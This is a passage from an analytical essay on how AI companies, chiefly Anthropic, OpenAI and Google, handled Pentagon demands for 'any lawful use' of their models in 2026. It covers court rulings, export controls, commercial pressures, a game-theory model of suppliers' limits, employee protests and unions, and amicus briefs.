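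In April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Lin and the D.C. Circuit keeps its present view, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take up the dispute.

### When the state wanted more caution

While the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits, other parts of the government sought to restrict AI companies' model releases in 2026. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's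 request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Export controls are in some ways a stronger tool than a supply-chain designation. The Pentagon can remove a company only from its own supply chain, whereas the Commerce Department took Anthropic products away from every customer for 19 days, without first having to call the company a saboteur. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary review of agency action that Lin applied to the § 3252 designation, so companies have fewer grounds to challenge them.

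The government was gentler over cryptography research in early December. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies reported to the government. The National Security Agency then asked both to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

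The agency has a plausible case, since an attack on widely used encryption could expose banks and hospitals before anyone can repair the damage. It also has its own interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but not slow down, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

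The government resisted a limit on its own use of a model but sought limits on what companies release to others or discover, so it would be wrong to call it opposed to caution. In each case, it wanted the final say over which precautions apply. Unlike the Pentagon's demand, the agency's request apparently came without a threat, and the companies could respond with their own measures.

### The price of refusal

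Part of the penalty for Anthropic was an ordinary commercial loss. A supplier that rejects an essential term loses the sale, and Anthropic could bear the loss of its Pentagon agreement.

The threat to its other business was much larger. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. In a forecast made for a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and would lose several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then Lin's preliminary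 order was protecting the company.

The courts have reduced this penalty without removing it. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, Law360). A contractor that uses Claude in one department and serves the Pentagon from another may decide that keeping the two separate is too much trouble. Cautious customers can therefore produce some of the same effect as Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, even though the ban had no legal basis.

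If Lin's ruling prevails, other suppliers may refuse a term and criticise the government in public, and should expect at worst to lose the contract. The appeals court's ruling would allow the refusal itself to justify an exclusion that also reaches a supplier's partners. Keeping quiet would not necessarily help then, because the majority's test depends on what the product does, not on what its maker says or intends.

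The appeals court's reasoning also discourages companies from enforcing their limits by technical means. Henderson objected that a contractor becomes a risk once it is both willing and able to enforce its restrictions. Anthropic's bans were purely contractual, and it still lost. OpenAI says its safety stack gives it far more power to deny a function than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI is protected because the department agreed to the arrangement, but a future secretary who decided that its filters were unreasonably restrictive could use the same statute.

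Anthropic had advantages that a smaller company would lack. It could pay for two lawsuits, and the government still wanted its technology. In April, a few weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. The press reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. A start-up that depended on one government contract would probably have accepted the terms by the deadline of 5 p.m. on the Friday.

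## Money, rivals and national governments as pressures to accommodate

Anthropic could let the Pentagon's deadline pass partly because the contract was a small part of its business. The 2025 agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. When the department announced the award in July 2025, Anthropic's run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) was $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The contract would have equalled at most 2.5% of that.

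The share has shrunk since then because the rest of the business grew fast. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put Anthropic's run rate above $19 billion in early March 2026. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports revenue of $16.95 billion for the September quarter. At that pace, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. Fortune (2026) cites a run rate of over $40 billion for OpenAI, though the two companies may calculate run rate differently.

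| Company | Period | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025 | $4 billion (run rate) | 2.5% |
| Anthropic | Early March 2026 | $19 billion (run rate) | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion (run rate) | Under 0.25% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 2025 | About $400 billion | 0.025% |

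xAI is harder to place, because it now belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military. SpaceX said in its own share prospectus that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus puts government contracts at less than 1% of its annual revenue.

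So Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably did not need the money from these contracts. They may have wanted the contracts that could follow, since the department can turn a successful prototype into a production order without another competition. A company that turns down the first small agreement may not get a chance at a larger one.

### What else the government can give or withhold

Good relations with Washington also help a company beyond the contract itself. Clearances and certifications obtained for one agency make it easier to sell to others. Data centres need land, power and often federal permits, and President Trump signed an order to speed up those permits in July 2025, the same month as the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and, as Anthropic learned in June 2026, of models. There is no public evidence that any company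 received a permit or a licence in return for accepting military terms, but executives negotiating with the Pentagon know that the same administration runs the departments that issue them.

The losses are easier to document than the favours. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the government's measures of February 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The company also told investors that export restrictions like those of June could return. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

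These warnings deserve more weight than most in a prospectus because the events they describe had already happened once. Lawyers list many possible disasters so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned.

Anthropic also had an unusual amount at stake with investors. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs, roughly 300 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had just returned to an operating loss, which makes outside capital more important. A hostile post from the president in the week of the sale could cost Anthropic far more than any military contract would bring in.

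Anthropic's structure offers some protection against this. The founders' holding company will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore could not vote to make the company drop its limits. They could still sell their shares, and the founders might decide that the limits were too expensive.

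### How one supplier's acceptance weakens another's refusal

Even a company that can do without the money has to consider whether refusing the army's terms would achieve anything. If a rival accepts them, the army gets a model without the limits the company wanted anyway.

Suppose two firms, A and B, can both supply an army, and both would like it to accept limits on use. The work is worth 4 units. If both firms accept "any lawful use" or both refuse it, they share the work equally, but if only one accepts, that firm gets all the work. Each firm also values limits that hold across the whole army at 1 unit, and the army accepts such limits only if both firms insist on them. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

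| | B insists on limits | B accepts any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A accepts any lawful use** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If B insists, A gets 3 by insisting and 4 by accepting. If B accepts, A gets nothing by insisting and 2 by accepting. Whatever B does, A does better by accepting. The same is true of B, so both accept and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had insisted.

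The result depends on how much the firms value the limits. A firm that accepts alone wins 2 extra units of work. If each firm valued the limits at more than 2, neither would want to undercut a rival that was holding out, though a firm that expected its rival to give in would still do better to give in too. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the extra work is a fraction of 1% of revenue, so if the contract money were the only pressure, even a fairly mild preference for limits should have been enough for each to hold out if the other did.

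Official goodwill changes the calculation much more. Suppose any firm that insists on limits also loses 2 units through hostile regulation or frightened customers. Two firms that hold out together would then get 1 each, less than the 2 each they would get by accepting, so they would give in even if they could make a binding agreement to hold out.

Without such a penalty, a common standard would solve the problem, because neither firm could undercut the other. OpenAI moved toward such a standard when it asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, but this would preserve limits only if those terms included them. A third supplier could also ignore the standard, and competitors that agree to refuse a customer's terms may face antitrust problems.

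It also helps if a product is hard to replace. Suppose B accepts alone but can take over only a quarter of A's work. B then gets 2.5 units, less than the 3 it would have got if both had insisted. In this example, B gains by undercutting A only if it can take over more than half of A's work.

Law is the most dependable solution. If Congress banned a military use of AI models, the army could not lawfully buy them for that purpose from any company, so a company that refused would not lose the business to a rival.

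In the model, a firm cares only about whether limits hold, not about its own part in breaking them. Anthropic refused even though it knew the department could turn to competitors. It may have wanted no part in certain uses, whatever its rivals did, or thought its reputation was worth more than the contract. It may also have expected the department to back down because Claude would be hard to replace.

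### Replacing Claude

In February 2026 the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", as Under Secretary Michael later told reporters, including Vincent. An administration official complained that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was unworkable, but conceded that any break would need "an orderly replacement" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)).

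The 180-day period set by the department's removal order of early March ended at the beginning of September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

Competitors were keen to take Anthropic's place. By April, generals and investors were calling small defence AI companies they had previously paid little attention to, according to Stone's *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). The department signed its agreements with eight larger companies on 1 May, and in June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

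Fortune (2026) reported that on 15 June the department announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. On 10 September Michael put the figure at about 90% and said that Maven, the targeting system, had switched months earlier. Neither figure came with an explanation of how the department had counted.

The 180 days had passed by then. The Korean news site iNews24, relaying a BBC report of 5 October, wrote that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, later than planned because Claude was built into so many systems. The replacement took a little over seven months, measured from Trump's order to the BBC report.

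It is hard to tell whether the new models are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the fight against Anthropic and offered no test results. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. That isn't a fair test of the models either, because the official mainly blamed the government platform's lack of features, such as the ability to build agents.

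Companies working for the Pentagon began to switch from Claude even faster than the Pentagon did. Within about a week of Hegseth's post, ten start-ups backed by J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Their investor said most of them had large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly. Anthropic told customers the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of contracts with the department, which is the use these start-ups gave up.

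Claude was therefore hard enough to replace that the department kept using it in a war after declaring it a security risk. This gave Anthropic several months in which the department might have relented, but it did not save the two limits. The next supplier to object will probably have less time. Michael concluded from the episode that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon should have several models because any one company may fall behind. His reasoning was sensible, but a department that can move work between models in a week has little incentive to accept any supplier's conditions.

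Some officials also hoped the May agreements with Anthropic's competitors would push it to drop its reservations about the lawful-use standard, according to a New York Times report cited by Warren. This seems to have failed. Anthropic had said in February that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and it was still contesting its exclusion in court in the autumn. The pressure may have worked better on the companies that signed, because each could see how many others were available.

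### What had kept AI firms away before

For years, the Pentagon struggled to attract commercial AI companies at all. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, examined the reasons. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, age, location and experience with the Pentagon, then interviewed a sample of them about why they had answered as they did.

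The firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but Bowne concludes that contract law and procurement procedures were among the most significant obstacles to working with it. Companies wanted to get contracts quickly, negotiate the terms and adjust them as the work went on. Fixed requirements put them off, as did rules unknown in the commercial market.

The survey also included questions about whether firms trusted the department to use AI ethically, were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, and worried about their image. One of Bowne's six recommendations was for the department to work with industry and others on an ethical framework. Most of the rest concerned contracts, training and the budget process.

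If Bowne is right, the Pentagon could bring in many companies just by making its contracts easier to sign. The 2025 awards used the flexible type of agreement he recommends, and all four companies signed before Hegseth made "any lawful use" a general requirement. His findings also suggest a drawback to that requirement, since his participants disliked fixed terms of this kind.

The study can't show how today's frontier laboratories weigh ethics against a sale, because Bowne finished it before any of them had a large military business. He was also serving in the US armed forces and set out to help the department attract suppliers, so he concentrated on obstacles it could remove.

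### People who move between companies and the state

AI companies have brought in people who know their military customers well. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Anthropic's trust, which chooses most of the company's directors, is meant to include people with expertise in national security. Richard Fontaine, who runs a defence think tank in Washington, became a trustee in 2025. That August, Anthropic also set up an advisory council that included former senators and senior defence and intelligence officials.

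Some technology executives have also taken government or military roles. Michael was an executive at Uber before he became the official who negotiated with Anthropic. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. The unit, called Detachment 201, included Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, who had previously led research at OpenAI. OpenAI's Pentagon award followed within days, though negotiations must have begun well before the ceremony.

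An executive who advises an army that buys from his employer has an obvious conflict of interest. Even if he takes no part in any purchase, he may come to see the army's needs as his own, and he will find it awkward to tell fellow officers that his company won't sell them something. The company also learns useful information about what the army plans to buy.

It is much harder to show that these people changed a company's rules. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use five months before Nakasone arrived. Anthropic had a national security specialist among its trustees and a council full of former officials, and still refused the Pentagon's terms. Former officials can also strengthen a company's limits, because they know which of the department's assurances are reliable. Companies may hire them mainly because they have already decided to do military work, which would make the appointments more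 a result of accommodation than a cause.

### Companies that serve other states

Like some American AI companies, the French company Mistral supplies its own country's armed forces. Mistral was founded in 2023 and makes general-purpose language models similar to those of its American rivals. In early 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models, which it planned to run on French infrastructure. Mistral had announced a partnership in 2025 with Helsing, a German company that develops AI for combat aircraft and makes strike drones.

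Helsing is closer to an ordinary defence contractor and has had no ban on weapons to abandon. It has worked for armed forces since it was founded in 2021, and its main public commitments are to sell only to democracies and to keep a person involved in critical decisions. Mistral has released many of its models under a standard open licence that permits any use, including military use, so a ministry that runs such a model on its own computers needs no further permission from the company.

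There is therefore little sign of accommodation in either case, at least in the sense of loosening a stated limit. This may mean only that the European companies promised less than Anthropic or OpenAI, not that they are more cautious. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also made work for European armies easier to defend in public, and a government that wants an alternative to American suppliers has good reason to treat a domestic one gently.

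China's companies have less freedom to refuse. Since the mid-2010s, the government's military-civil fusion policy has encouraged civilian companies and universities to contribute to military technology. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support state intelligence work. But much of the cooperation may be ordinary business, with private firms bidding for army contracts to make money.

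DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, prohibited military use in the licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a common software licence with no such ban, and in March it did the same with an updated V3. Between those two releases, the state-owned arms maker Norinco promoted a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

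This looks like what OpenAI did when it deleted its own ban. But the MIT licence is also an obvious choice for a company that wants as many people as possible to use its models, and no public evidence shows that the Chinese army asked for the change. A private request would probably leave no trace outside China. The old ban may have made little difference to the army, since military researchers in China had already adapted one of Meta's Llama models, whose licence prohibited military use.

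Companies in the United States also accommodate the armed forces without being publicly threatened. Nobody is known to have threatened OpenAI, Meta or Google before they loosened their rules, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private talks months before Hegseth's ultimatum.

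## Pressure from employees, customers and outside groups

In 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. In 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI tried to stop or limit much broader agreements but achieved far less.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 as its first major attempt to use AI from technology companies. The military's 1,100 drones filmed more than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon wanted software to classify the people and objects in the images, partly to improve its strikes against Islamic State. According to The Intercept (2018), Google quietly won an 18-month contract that September through an intermediary, ECS Federal. Google executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

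Google's staff began to hear about Project Maven in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. In April, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel the project, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Software Ethics Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*).

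Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's Pentagon contract, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). That was almost 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen resigned. Some of them thought people rather than algorithms should do such potentially lethal work, and some complained that executives had stopped listening. Google replied that its software only flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives. It also said the software was open source, in which case the military could have kept using it without Google's help.

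On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google would finish the work in March 2019, and it did not promise to avoid other military AI. Days later it published the AI principles, including the weapons ban it deleted in 2025. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner attributes the withdrawal to the principles. Google mentioned them at the time, but also said that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

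After Google left the programme, Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Maven later grew into the targeting system that ran Claude during the Iran war. The protest therefore had little effect on what the military could do, although it changed what Google did. It also damaged Google's reputation as a supplier. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of what happened in 2018.

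### The letters of 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the lab to end military access to its technology and set up a body to prevent it in future, but Google kept the Nimbus contract.

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 set off a much larger round of letters. In the best known, "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the department's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* put the total at over 450, and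 TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that it eventually reached nearly a thousand. Workers and organisers at Amazon, Microsoft and other firms signed similar letters (HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*).

OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, while people were still signing the letter. It announced red lines on the same two subjects, so it could say it had respected the letter, but it had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic was refusing.

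At Google, Turner thought the company had learned to withstand petitions and would not care if a hundred engineers quit, but that it might listen to a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore organised a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 people signed the petition within a day or two. They asked Dean to do all he could to prevent an agreement that crossed "these basic red lines", according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*.

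Turner also spent his holidays writing 25 pages of contract terms and rules for a review body. Dean would have appointed the body, and Google's cloud business would have had two of its seven seats. It could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Management could have overruled it, but would have had to tell the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the idea when he and Turner met in March. Demis Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner says he never received an assessment.

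In late April, with an agreement close, more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai asking him to "reject any classified workloads". They saw no other way to be sure that Google would not become associated with serious harm. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

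A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the letter later reached about a thousand names. Staff had asked for limits, and Google's agreement does state that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, legal experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

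### Resignations and a union

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March over the Pentagon agreement. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved "more deliberation than they got". Turner left Google after it signed.

Dean left Google in August. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. Several other prominent researchers left on the same day, when Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Fortune (2026) describes a laboratory troubled by stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout. The evidence is too weak to count Dean's exit as a protest.

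Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids and resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She said she could not stay at a company whose technology makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC found several others who had recently left DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

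Other employees want to stay and bargain. In May 2026 staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, they made three demands that concern military work:

- Google should restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance.
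- It should create an independent ethics body.
- Individuals should have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

The campaign also included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving core products such as Gemini. The CWU said 98% of its voting members at DeepMind backed the bid, but Google pointed out that there had been no vote of the whole staff.

Talks on voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, for a ballot whose result would bind the company (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). A union official accused management of treating the talks as "box-ticking", while Google said it had acted in good faith. (Google also agreed that month to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, after a new law gave unions access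 to workplaces, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.)

Winning the ballot might not give staff much say over weapons. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports management's argument that the union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it guarantees bargaining over roughly those subjects, and anything further needs the employer's agreement. A recognised union could still make a dispute over contracts more damaging for Google, because the 1,000 or so staff it would represent would already be organised.

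So far, the protests at DeepMind have affected employment terms more than the terms of military contracts. After Liguori published a clause that barred staff from ever disparaging the company, Google began looking at how to amend it, according to Steinhorn. Google has also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review, but nobody has shown that the letters influenced that decision.

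### What customers did

Consumers reacted faster than employees could organise. In the days after OpenAI announced its agreement, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300%, to almost four times the usual number, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while (Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so this could still have been a small share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion by August, which suggests that the boycott did no lasting damage, though the company might have grown faster without it.

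Consumers were applauding Anthropic, and they could easily switch chatbots to make a point. Business customers, however, were under pressure to avoid the company. Firms with Pentagon contracts had good reason to stay away from it, and some defence start-ups had already dropped Claude.

Public support for Anthropic's refusal even counted slightly against it in court. When the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation in April, the judges cited evidence that the company had gained from refusing. They quoted Amodei telling his staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store, along with an article that called the lost $200 million perhaps "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years" (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*). The judges still accepted that Anthropic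 would probably suffer some harm it could not recover.

OpenAI changed its agreement after the backlash. On 2 March, three days after the signing, it published the added sentences on domestic surveillance. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Kalinowski had not yet resigned, so her departure can't have caused the change. Customers, employees, lawyers and Amodei had all criticised the agreement at the same time, so it is impossible to separate their effects.

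The published amendments did not change the wording on autonomous weapons. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought some of the company's vaguer wording served an internal purpose. Glover reports that she told The Verge such language "allows leaders also not to lie to their employees" if the Pentagon uses a model lawfully without their knowledge. If she is right, pressure from staff can lead a company to choose its words more carefully without restricting the customer any further.

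### Anthropic's supporters in court

Anthropic's lawsuits attracted an unusual mixture of allies. The docket of the D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs in support of the company on 22 April alone. They came from:

- four trade associations that represent much of the technology industry, in a joint brief, and a separate association of app developers
- former secretaries of the armed services, former national security officials and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary
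- the American Civil Liberties Union, with the Center for Democracy and Technology
- free-speech and libertarian groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute
- 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, several investors and a teachers' union
- employees of Google and OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity

Thayer's was the only outside brief for the government.

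Many of these allies were defending something other than Anthropic's two limits. The clearest example is *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which TechNet filed with three other trade associations. The associations argued that the Pentagon had turned an ordinary disagreement over contract terms into a security finding and skipped the steps Congress required. They wrote that if an agency can do that, the procurement rules protect no one, and technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. They also complained that their members had spent weeks trying to interpret social media posts.

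These arguments do not depend on whether mass surveillance is wrong or autonomous weapons are unreliable. The associations could have made nearly the same argument for a supplier that refused to accept late payment. The free-speech groups would presumably also have defended a company the government punished for the opposite opinions. A company that accepted "any lawful use" could support Anthropic on these grounds without contradicting itself, since it too would want to be free to reject a later contract term.

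More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, signed a brief warning that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness. According to Turner, who signed it, they also said as experts that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Microsoft filed a brief too, but Google did not, although Turner had urged its lawyers to.

Some likely allies took no public position. Turner says that at a February conference in Paris, members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business. The association's leaders promised a formal poll, but by his account neither the poll nor the statement ever appeared.

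The appeals court ruled against Anthropic in September despite the briefs, but the employees' brief may have had an effect outside the courtroom. A former official told The New York Times that it added to the Pentagon's worries that Google might back out of an agreement, and Turner believes it helped slow the negotiations. The talks resumed, and Google signed about seven weeks after the brief.

### When protest works

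One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees had never had much direct power, and had won by making a project more trouble than it was worth. If so, protest should work best when the company can't easily replace its staff, the contract is visible, the deal is at an early stage, and the customer has not yet built the product into its operations. The table compares the three main cases.

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, early March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
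|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | AI engineers scarce | Leading researchers scarce | Leading researchers scarce, other staff less secure |
| Visibility | High once the press reported it | High; the company announced the deal itself | Low; many staff never heard of it |
| Stage | About six months into a pilot | Just signed, some terms still open | Not yet signed when staff wrote |
| Product built in? | No | Not on classified networks | Not on classified networks |
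| Outcome | Contract not renewed | New limits on surveillance | Signed, with no enforceable limits |

The protest at Google failed in 2026 although the stage was as early and dependence on the product as low as in 2018, so those two conditions can't explain the failure. Visibility fits the results better than either. Google never told its staff that it was negotiating or that it had signed, according to the researcher, and some employees did not know there was a letter to sign. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder.

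Anthropic's record suggests the same thing. There is no sign that its employees protested publicly when the company gave up most of its restrictions in autumn 2025, but it did so in private talks.

The evidence on scarcity is mixed. In July 2026 union leaders gave Google a petition for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)). It had 4,500 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter against classified work. People who fear for their jobs are in a poor position to threaten to quit. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people, so its researchers are better placed. But nobody has really tested Turner's theory about a few irreplaceable people, because none of them is known to have threatened to leave before Google signed.

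Two other differences probably mattered more. In 2018 Google could give up Maven and lose only the contract and some goodwill. By April 2026 the government had shown that it would try to ruin a company that refused its terms, so employees would have had to make signing hurt Google more than refusing would. The Pentagon also needed Google less than it had needed OpenAI. When OpenAI asked for amendments in early March, the department had just banned the only model it was using on classified networks and badly wanted a replacement. Google was negotiating weeks later, after OpenAI and xAI had signed.

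Three cases are too few to settle which condition matters most, but they suggest that protesters have their best chance in the short period after a deal becomes public and before the customer has alternatives.

### Whether employees should have a say

Some people would be glad that the protests mostly failed. Altman said in March that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, a remark that seemed aimed at Anthropic. The objection applies more strongly to employees. Nobody elected them, and many of DeepMind's staff in London can't vote in American elections. The thousand or so people who signed the April letter were also only about half a per cent of Alphabet's workforce, and it is hard to see why they should decide what tools the US military may use.

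Employees can reply that they made no such decision. A person who resigns withholds only their own work, and the state can still buy from someone else, as it did when Google left Maven. The union's demand for an individual right to refuse projects is similarly limited, because it would let a researcher avoid weapons work without stopping a willing colleague from doing it. The unions are also using a procedure that an elected parliament created.

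This reply is less convincing for demands that bind the whole company, such as restoring the weapons pledge, because those would also restrict colleagues who disagree. It is weakest for a joint letter like "We Will Not Be Divided". If researchers with scarce skills at every leading laboratory refused together, the Pentagon would have no other supplier, and their refusal would amount to the veto that critics fear. The signatories could answer that they asked for only two limits, one of which protects citizens from surveillance by their own government. Voters had no chance to approve or reject the agreements either, since officials and companies negotiated them in private.

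## How arms makers and war suppliers have described their responsibility

Chemical and aircraft companies had to defend their military work to senators, students and shareholders long before AI companies did. Four questions make their answers easier to compare:

- Who, according to the company, decides how to use the product?
- What does the company take its "responsibility" to cover?
- How much does it depend on the state for its income?
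- What would it lose by refusing?

### Du Pont and the "merchants of death"

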